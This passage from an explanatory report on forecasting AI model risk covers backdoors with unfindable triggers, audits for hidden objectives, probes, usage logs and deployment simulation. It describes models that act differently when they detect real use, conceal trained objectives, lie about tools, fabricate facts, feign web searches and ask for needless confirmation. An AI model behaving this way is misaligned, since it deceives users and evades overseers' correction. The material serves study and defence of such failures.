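That was still true on December 1, 2026, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The largest number of this family that anyone has factored has 896 bits, compared with 2,048 for RSA-2048. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September using Claude and idle graphics processors. The tracking site estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method.

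A quantum computer might factor the number sooner. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, calculated that about 23,000 qubits of a particular design could do it in 3.14 days if one of the two main types of error never occurred. The largest number that quantum hardware has factored with this algorithm so far is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?*.

Random testing has almost no chance of finding this trigger, because fewer than one in 10^307 random numbers of the right length is one of the two primes. Red-teaming doesn't help either, because testers could know exactly what the model does and still be unable to write the input that sets it off. Developers who train a model on every failure their testers find would therefore never train on this one.

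In this example, estimating the model's failure rate over a distribution of prompts would also miss the hidden behaviour, for any distribution that someone can sample from. Suppose a computer could generate prompts of which 1 in a trillion contained the factors of RSA-2048. Then anyone could factor RSA-2048 by generating a few trillion prompts and multiplying the numbers in each one to check them. Nobody can do that, so no distribution that a computer can sample with little compute gives the trigger a probability as high as 1 in a trillion. Even a perfectly accurate mechanistic estimate over such a distribution would therefore show that the model almost never fails.

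If someone publishes the factors, people will paste them into chatbots within hours, so the probability in deployment could jump in a single day. Γ, the cap on how much more common an input can be in use than under D, would have to be astronomical to cover this. Testers could then add the factors to their tests, so the danger would be greatest before they did, or if whoever found the factors kept them secret.

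Someone who understood the weights might get further. They could find the part of the network that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, force the comparison to come out as a match, and see how the model responds without having to produce the input. But the network might carry out the check in a form that nobody can recognise, and determining whether two circuits compute the same function in general takes a great deal of computation. Forcing internal values can also produce false alarms. A model that predicts how a hostile opponent will act needs a way to work out hostile plans, and forcing the wrong value could make a harmless model act on them.

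A model may have a hidden behaviour that no input triggers. For example, it could be set to misbehave on any text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit code, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved that it does. Even an inspector who understood this model completely couldn't say for certain whether it behaves well on every input.

### Would ordinary training produce such a thing?

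The theorems on backdoors all concern someone who deliberately hides a trigger, so they give no reason to expect a hidden trigger in a model whose developer trained it honestly.

Christiano called his own example silly, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it, because the factors never appear in the training data and so training never rewards or corrects the model's response to them. A more plausible version is the deceptive model that ARC worries about, if it misbehaves only when it has convincing evidence that it is in real use. The factors of RSA-2048 would be excellent evidence, because no tester could have supplied them. A model that had learned to act on such evidence in general would respond to the factors even though nobody had planted that specific trigger.

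Cryptographic theorems can't establish whether training ever produces such a rule in real models. They do show that an expert reading the weights and finding nothing can't be a general proof of safety, though it can still be evidence about models that nobody designed to resist inspection.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

A user who can stop a backdoor from working may not need to know whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input can sometimes stop a backdoor. Whatever the original model does, the average can't change much between two inputs that are closer together than some distance σ, so a trigger that differs from an ordinary input by much less than σ stops working.

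The guarantee that the averaged model is still accurate further requires that the right answers change smoothly from one input to the next and that the input distribution be smooth. These assumptions suit a loan model, where an extra dollar of income should hardly ever matter, much better than they suit language, where adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer. The method also does nothing about triggers that change an input by more than σ, such as adding two 300-digit primes to a prompt, and a larger σ reduces accuracy.

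*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that recover the right answer for one input from the model's answers to other inputs, so nobody has to read the weights or detect the backdoor. The methods assume that the right answers lie close to a simple mathematical function, such as a linear one or a polynomial. The model must also be accurate on average under a stated input distribution, because most of those other answers need to be right. Predicting a physical quantity might meet these conditions, but nobody knows of a simple function that describes what a chatbot should write.

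*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, models a different defence as a game. An attacker alters a function so that its output changes on a trigger but stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and then a single input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. This is easier than ruling out triggers in advance, because the defender doesn't have to anticipate the input.

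These results depend on the trigger being drawn at random from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so that the attacker can't choose it. If the defender has unlimited computing power, their chances depend essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Classes with a lower VC dimension are easier to defend. A defender with realistic computing power can efficiently defend any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which is broad enough to include neural networks in general.

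This game does not cover the factors of RSA-2048, because a random draw from ordinary text would never contain them. A filter could still recognise them easily by multiplying any two long numbers in a prompt and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but its designer would have to know to look for this trigger.

### Searching a real model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested what inspectors can do in practice. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade responses during training, even where those programs grade badly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective within three days. The fourth team,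 which could only query the model, didn't find it.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the flaws in reward models. A buyer who receives only the weights would have less information than those teams did.

The objective was also much easier to find than a rare trigger would be, because it affected answers to ordinary requests. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because its training documents described reward models as favouring chocolate. An audit that can explain strange behaviour on everyday prompts may still miss hidden behaviour in a model that responds normally to all of them. The teams had also been told to look for something suspicious, so the experiment gives little idea of how often auditors would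 wrongly flag a model with no hidden objective.

### What a good probe can measure

Reading the weights can expose some triggers that efficient querying would miss. Srivastava constructs a case in which every deployment input is a trigger, yet an efficient tester who can only query the model does no better than guessing whether the model is safe. The proof assumes that the tester can't run one of the model's internal functions on inputs they choose. Running that function would make triggers easy to produce. Someone with the weights might be able to extract the function, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

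Srivastava also considers an evaluator with a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity on an input and guesses whether a trigger is present. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. If it flags a share q of deployment inputs, then the share that really are triggers is

p = (q − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

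Suppose the probe flags 90% of triggers and 5% of other inputs. If it flags 13.5% of a month's inputs, triggers make up (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, of the month's inputs. The evaluator can then calculate the risk from this share and the average harm on each kind of input.

Estimating how common triggers are from how often a probe flags inputs works well for common triggers and badly for rare ones. Suppose a probe flags 90% of inputs that contain a trigger and 5% of those that don't. If triggers are 1 in a million, it flags 5.000085% of all inputs, compared with 5% if there are none. The evaluator would need about 66 billion inputs before random variation shrank to the size of that difference, and would have to know the false alarm rate almost exactly. A probe with far fewer false alarms would need far fewer inputs, but measuring its accuracy requires examples of the trigger, which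 nobody has if the trigger is the factorisation of RSA-2048.

The harm that triggers cause is even harder to estimate, and the paper's formula for it seems to contain a mistake. Suppose 1 test input in 1,000 is a trigger that always causes harm, and no other input does. With the probe above, the formula gives an average harm per trigger of about 2% instead of 100%, because most of the inputs the probe flags are false alarms. A different correction could fix this, but the evaluator would still need enough triggers in the tests to measure their effects.

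Even a perfect probe can't determine q from the weights alone. It has to be run on a sample of deployment inputs, and that sample may come from a slightly different distribution. Srivastava calculates that if a share τ of the probability has moved to other inputs, the risk estimate can be wrong by a further τ times the extra harm that a trigger causes. A 5% change in the traffic since the sample was taken could therefore hide a risk of up to 5 percentage points.

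## How do developers find out what inputs a model meets?

Developers need a sample of deployment inputs to use probes or importance weighting, or to estimate the cap Γ. They take this sample from records of how people have used earlier models.

Software engineers summarize a program's use in an operational profile, which John Musa described in 1993. The profile lists every operation the program performs and the probability of each. In an example from Musa (1999), fax calls make up 15% of a telephone service's operations, and one type of answered voice call makes up 18%. Engineers test each operation in proportion to its share, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

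### Testing in proportion to use

Suppose a chatbot has three kinds of use, and its developer runs 10,000 tests in proportion:

| Kind of use | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | 70% | 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% |
| General questions | 29% | 2,900 | 29 | 1% |
| Drug doses | 1% | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The overall failure rate is 0.41%. If the mix of uses later changes to 60%, 30% and 10%, the developer can calculate the new rate, 0.86%, without running more tests, as long as the failure rate within each kind of use stays the same.

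The mix can also determine which of two models is safer. Suppose a newer model fails on 0.1% of writing tasks, 0.5% of general questions and 10% of drug questions. Under the first mix, its failure rate is about 0.32%, lower than the older model's 0.41%. Under the second, it is 1.21%, higher than the older model's 0.86%.

Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The guidance describes a safety test as a check of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. It covers people who want something harmful as well as people who ask in good faith about something risky, such as the dose of a drug. These scores give a failure rate for real use only if the mix of inputs also comes from real use.

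Testing in proportion is wasteful when the rare uses are the dangerous ones. Five failures in 100 tests are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. If a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as any other failure, drug questions also account for over 90% of the expected harm. To measure expected harm as precisely as possible with a fixed number of tests, a standard result in survey statistics gives each kind of use a number of tests proportional to

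p × h × √(r(1 − r))

where p is its share of use, h the harm per failure and r the failure rate. In this example, about 8,100 of the 10,000 tests would go to drug questions. The developer would then weight the results by p and h, so the profile is still necessary even though the tests no longer match it.

Chatbot users type every request into the same text box, so the developer has to define the categories of use and then work out which one each message belongs to. This is unnecessary for a telephone service with a fixed menu of operations, because its software can identify which one it is running.

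### Sampling and labelling logs

The result of taking a uniform random sample of the logs depends on the unit sampled. Suppose one user has a 50-message conversation about code, and 50 other users each ask one question about cooking. Code makes up half of the messages but only about 2% of the conversations. Since the risk R is an average over responses, a sample of responses comes closest to what a safety estimate needs.

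Published studies sample conversations in different ways. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for analysing conversations with its Claude models. For some analyses, they sampled responses and kept only the latest one from each conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. For others, they sampled whole conversations, which weights all conversations equally. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, drew about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's logs, picked one message from each, and reweighted the results to match the total number of messages each day.

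Developers use language models to sort conversations, because a million are too many for people to read and many users wouldn't want anyone to read theirs. In the ChatGPT study, the researchers never saw the messages. One program removed personal details, and another, GPT-5 mini, put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself.

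*How People Use ChatGPT* checked its labels against human judgements of public conversations. A commentary with the same title points out that this check used only 149 conversations. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the human judges' agreement with each other was 0.46 on topics and 0.13 on whether the user seemed satisfied.

Labels of that quality can show that writing is a common use, but they are much less useful for measuring rare uses because of false alarms, which are also a problem for probes that look for rare triggers. If the labeller wrongly adds 1% of all other messages to a category that makes up 0.1%, the category will seem eleven times its true size.

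### How Clio groups conversations

A fixed list of categories also can't reveal a use that nobody thought of. Clio starts without one and builds its categories from the conversations:

1. A model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio also records attributes such as the language and the number of turns.
2. Another program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
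3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its embeddings, and repeats. In practice k can be many thousands.
4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.
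5. A model reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description. Another model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio combines the clusters into broader groups. Analysts see the titles and the number of conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

Clio's broader groups leave out a lot of detail. In one example, a user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put this request in a cluster about technical guidance on language models, then in a broader group about machine learning, and finally in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A question about which concepts are metaphysically real went into the same top-level group. A developer designing tests would need the lowest level.

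Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. It assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as illegal drugs and dangerous medical procedures, accuracy was 84%. They suspect this was partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples. Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

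These results are good, but they are for common topics. Each topic in the first test made up about one conversation in 20, so the 94% is little evidence of how Clio handles something that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

The privacy checks also seem to work in ordinary use. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information. That share fell to about 1.5% after summarization and to zero in the final descriptions. A model judged whether text contained private information, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 test cases. Tamkin and colleagues don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions.

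Clio discards small clusters to protect privacy, but this also removes rare inputs, which a safety team may most want to find. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the size limits and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

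Clio can find harm that isn't visible in any single conversation. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of evidence in mind when they preferred reviewing accounts to judging one query at a time. Clio is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

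### What people use chatbots for

By July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The mix had changed considerably in a year:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

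A developer who tested in proportion to the 2024 mix would have devoted 19% of the tests to writing and technical help that users no longer wanted from ChatGPT. Images and other media became about 3.5 times as common, so Γ would have to be at least 3.5 even for categories this broad. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly because existing users changed their habits, so following a fixed group of users wouldn't have avoided the problem.

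Some of the change may only reflect what the sample covers. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help declined because programmers moved to coding agents and to the API, which lets other software send requests to a model directly. Models still receive those inputs, but ChatGPT's logs no longer include them.

Anthropic's counterpart is its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, extended it to businesses that use the API. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) used transcripts from November 2025 and had Claude answer set questions about each one, such as how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded and how much autonomy it had. The next report, Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), covered February 5 to 12, 2026, which may not have been a typical week because it coincided with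 the release of a new model. Anthropic's June report (2026) sampled at a higher rate, which shows how use varies from hour to hour. Anthropic designed these measures to study the economy, so a safety team would have to add its own measures of harm. It could still use the figures on autonomy, since people are less likely to notice a mistake when a model works alone.

One company's usage profile can be badly wrong for another. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while an earlier Anthropic study put it at about 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve a job.

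Even these samples are small compared with total use. ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. A type of request that made up 1 in 10 million messages would have arrived about 260 times a day, but a sample of 1.1 million messages would have had only about a 10% chance of including even one.

### Public collections

Outside researchers can't check most of this. Another paper called *How people use ChatGPT* says these researchers can't read the conversations behind company studies or sort them into different categories. They rely instead on a few public collections, and two of the most popular contain about a million conversations each.

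WildChat collected conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for free through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and agreed that their conversations could become public. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the project behind Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Both datasets leave out people who had no reason to visit such a site, and anyone with a confidential document to summarise probably went elsewhere. Neither contains traffic from companies that have built a model into their own products.

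Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that a large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more messages that tested what a model could or would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. It may therefore be a better source of attacks than of ordinary use.

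Estimates for WildChat itself also disagree. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots* cites a Washington Post analysis in which 7% of 458 random queries were about coding. Clio found that coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in both collections. The margin of error on the Post's figure is only about 2 percentage points, so the gap is too wide to be chance and probably comes from what each analysis counted as coding. The second *How people use ChatGPT* paper estimates that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven times compared with a broader sample. A collection can have the wrong mix and still contain useful examples, so these figures don't show how well WildChat predicts a new model's behaviour.

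### Detecting a change in the inputs

A developer with recent logs can check whether the mix of inputs has changed since the model was tested. In a two-sample test, the developer samples messages from each period and measures how much the samples differ, for instance in the share of each topic. The developer then pools the samples, splits the pool in two at random many times, and measures the difference for each split. If the original difference is larger than almost all of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 messages from each period, a rise from 2% to 7% in one topic is about 17 times the standard error, so the test would easily detect it.

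Because topic shares can miss changes within a topic, another method trains a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, much as Ben-David and colleagues did to estimate the distance d. The classifier then sorts an equal mixture of old and new messages that it hasn't seen before. If nothing has changed, it can't do better than 50% except by luck. The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is

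½ + ½ × V

where V is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A classifier that is reliably right 60% of the time therefore shows that at least 20% of the traffic has changed.

Rare inputs barely affect this number. If a new jailbreak goes from never appearing to making up 1 in 100,000 messages, while everything else stays almost exactly the same, the best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 50.0005%. With fewer than about 10 billion messages, random variation in the accuracy would be larger than that difference. But at ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, people would send the jailbreak about 26,000 times a day.

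Counting works much better when the developer knows what to count. A sample of 300,000 new messages has a 95% chance of including this jailbreak at least once, and a program able to recognise it could report it immediately. Monitors that act on single inputs can also respond to one occurrence, provided they can recognise the danger.

Harmless changes, meanwhile, are easy to detect. Requests involving images jumped in April 2025 after ChatGPT released new image-generation features, and any test would have raised an alarm. With millions of messages a day, the inputs on almost any two days will differ by more than chance would explain. V counts every change equally, but a change affects the risk only if it involves inputs on which the model fails more or less often than average. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at what changed, and the lack of one is only weak evidence that the risk has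 stayed the same.

### Inputs missing from the records

Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, people who gave their age as under 18, and people who weren't logged in. They also excluded deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, and several protect privacy, but they make the data less suitable for estimating risk. Banned accounts are likely to contain unusually many harmful requests, and the same response may do more harm to a teenager than to an adult. As with inputs that never occur in tests, no upper bound on the failure rate can be lower than the missing groups' share of messages. OpenAI's safety staff may have access to more data than the study used.

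Business use is harder to study. The ChatGPT study and the results published by Tamkin and colleagues covered only consumer plans. Anthropic's safety investigations also cover part of its API traffic, but not that of trusted organisations whose agreements stop Anthropic from retaining any of their data. Customers with the most sensitive work seem the most likely to want such an agreement. The Economic Index does include API traffic, which mostly comes from businesses, according to Anthropic's *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (2026). Even a complete record of API requests wouldn't show what a customer's software does with the responses, or whether a pharmacist checks a dose before it's used.

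An agent's log also records only what the old model retrieved from files, web pages and other live systems at the time. This is a problem for developers who replay old logs with a new model, because the new model might open different pages.

Logs contain only inputs that have already reached a model, so developers can't use them to learn how people will use a new capability before its release. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company's staff had tested for the risks they could think of, but accepted that they couldn't anticipate all of them. After the launch, they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer, and used the results to improve their safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules.

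Developers who publish their models' weights may never see what inputs the models meet, even after release. Anyone can run such a model on their own hardware, and the conversations stay there. If the developer also runs a chat service, its logs cover only that service's users. They leave out people who downloaded the weights to keep their conversations private or to retrain the model so that it refuses less. The developer has no sample of those people's inputs from which to estimate a profile, a value of Γ or month-to-month changes.

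## Do recorded conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A developer with records of how people used its last model can give the same conversations to the next one and count the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on several releases and compared the forecast failure rates with the real rates after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Most forecasts were within a factor of two or three, but a few were badly wrong. On the main test, the forecasts did no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

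### Replaying old conversations

Call the old model Y and the new one X. Deployment simulation, as the researchers call the method, has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and deletes the rest.
2. X writes the next response to each prefix, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
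3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. A grader is a fixed prompt with which another model labels responses. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases X, it runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the rates.

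With a loss of 1 for each flagged response, the forecast is the risk R(θ_X, D_Y), an average over the single distribution D_Y, and the rate of flagged responses after release is R(θ_X, D_X). The two will be close if people's conversations with X resemble those with Y and X responds in the simulation as it would in the product.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If a grader misses the same kinds of case both times, the forecast can still match the later result. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, but the study only tests how well the simulation predicts what the graders will flag.

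### What the study measured

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate speech or encouraging delusions, and the other nine are mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing web search results.

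Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts and the real rates both come from this filtered traffic, so the exclusions don't make the comparison unfair. But the results don't show how well the method would work for businesses or for people who upload documents.

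The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the categories. The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance: that the simulation would beat the unchanged-rate forecast, that it would beat the Challenging Prompts, and that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 0.003%.

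The researchers filed their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release. The March predictions did not beat either of the simpler forecasts by a statistically significant margin. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made all its forecasts in retrospect.

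### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. In the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts cover, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases over three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large. Its lead on the nine categories is smaller when changes of any size are counted, with 20 of 27 correct against 16 for the Challenging Prompts.

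Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the scores tied at zero and the tie counted as a miss. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts were right seven times. The gap between 92% and 54% therefore depends heavily on one category, although a benchmark that can't detect a change is still a poor guide to deployment.

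OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the predicted rates. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and they mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.88 when the simulation provides the forecast and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used instead.

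These are some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

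The first three forecasts were very good. A developer who saw the first before release would have known that lying about tools would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

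The first hypothesis failed. The simulation beat the unchanged-rate forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast p and a real rate q, both small, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is about

q ln(q/p) − q + p

For fabricated facts, where the forecast was 2.5 times too low, this comes to about 0.0010. For calculator hacking, it is only about 0.0007 because that behavior is nine times rarer. The result therefore depends mainly on a few common categories. The simulation would have had the better average with fabricated facts excluded, and would have lost by far more with lying about tools excluded. The April version of the comparison favored the simulation, partly because someone entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

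Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered. Its error was smaller than that of the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and in those that do, a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation clearly contains information about large changes, but the previous model's rate is usually the better guide when little changes.

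The simulation predicted rates better than the Challenging Prompts benchmark in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). To turn a benchmark score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category to results from the three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The researchers don't treat the result as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the benchmark's estimates after seeing the outcomes.

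### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, so the third hypothesis held. The 0.003% threshold comes from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. The calculation assumes the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least 10 times.

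The main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that release and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour in time. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding test of a similar monitor for coding agents. OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a problem nobody had thought of. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least 2 out of 4 for severity, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and human reviewers at the time mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4.

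### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from the real product. The researchers separated the two by running the simulation again after release, this time with GPT-5.4's own conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 responds to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

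r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ]

The first bracket compares two sets of prefixes in the same simulated environment, so it measures the effect of the change in inputs. The second compares the simulated environment with the real one, using prefixes from the same traffic, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation was. The two errors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

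The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because live systems keep changing.

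This suggests that a developer can forecast common failures without knowing the next model's conversations very precisely. Prefixes from the previous model were close enough, at least between two similar chatbots released a few months apart. But a tool's response is also part of the model's input, so some of what the study counts as environment error is a failure to reproduce the inputs.

Rates also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

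### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm that researchers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using only tasks with a full record of the code. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each task, which GPT-5.4 had originally done, while a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

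The simulator could use four sources of information:

- The original run. If the new model made the same call as the old one, it could get the same result, including any temporary failure of a service. This matters because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
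- Read-only access to network services.

To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated version half the time. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four sources and 49.5% when it had all four.

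That is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were the same model, so the judge may miss the simulator's typical mistakes. Matching rates of misbehaviour matter more, and the rates did match when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, though OpenAI describes the match as only just within the margin of error. The original run also becomes less useful as the new model departs from it. If GPT-5.5 opens a file that GPT-5.4 never opened, the simulator can still read it from the copy of the code, but it has to guess how an unfamiliar outside service would respond.

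### What a replay leaves out

The simulation generates only one response per conversation, and every earlier reply came from the old model, so it can miss harms that build up over many turns. If a new model flattered users a little more in each reply, people might come to depend on it, but the recorded conversations would contain none of that history. The forecast for responses that encourage emotional reliance was three times too low, although the study doesn't establish why. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

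Old prefixes also can't show how people will use a new capability, and the researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind.

Finally, the simulation can't measure failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better in a category,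 compared with 50% for guessing.

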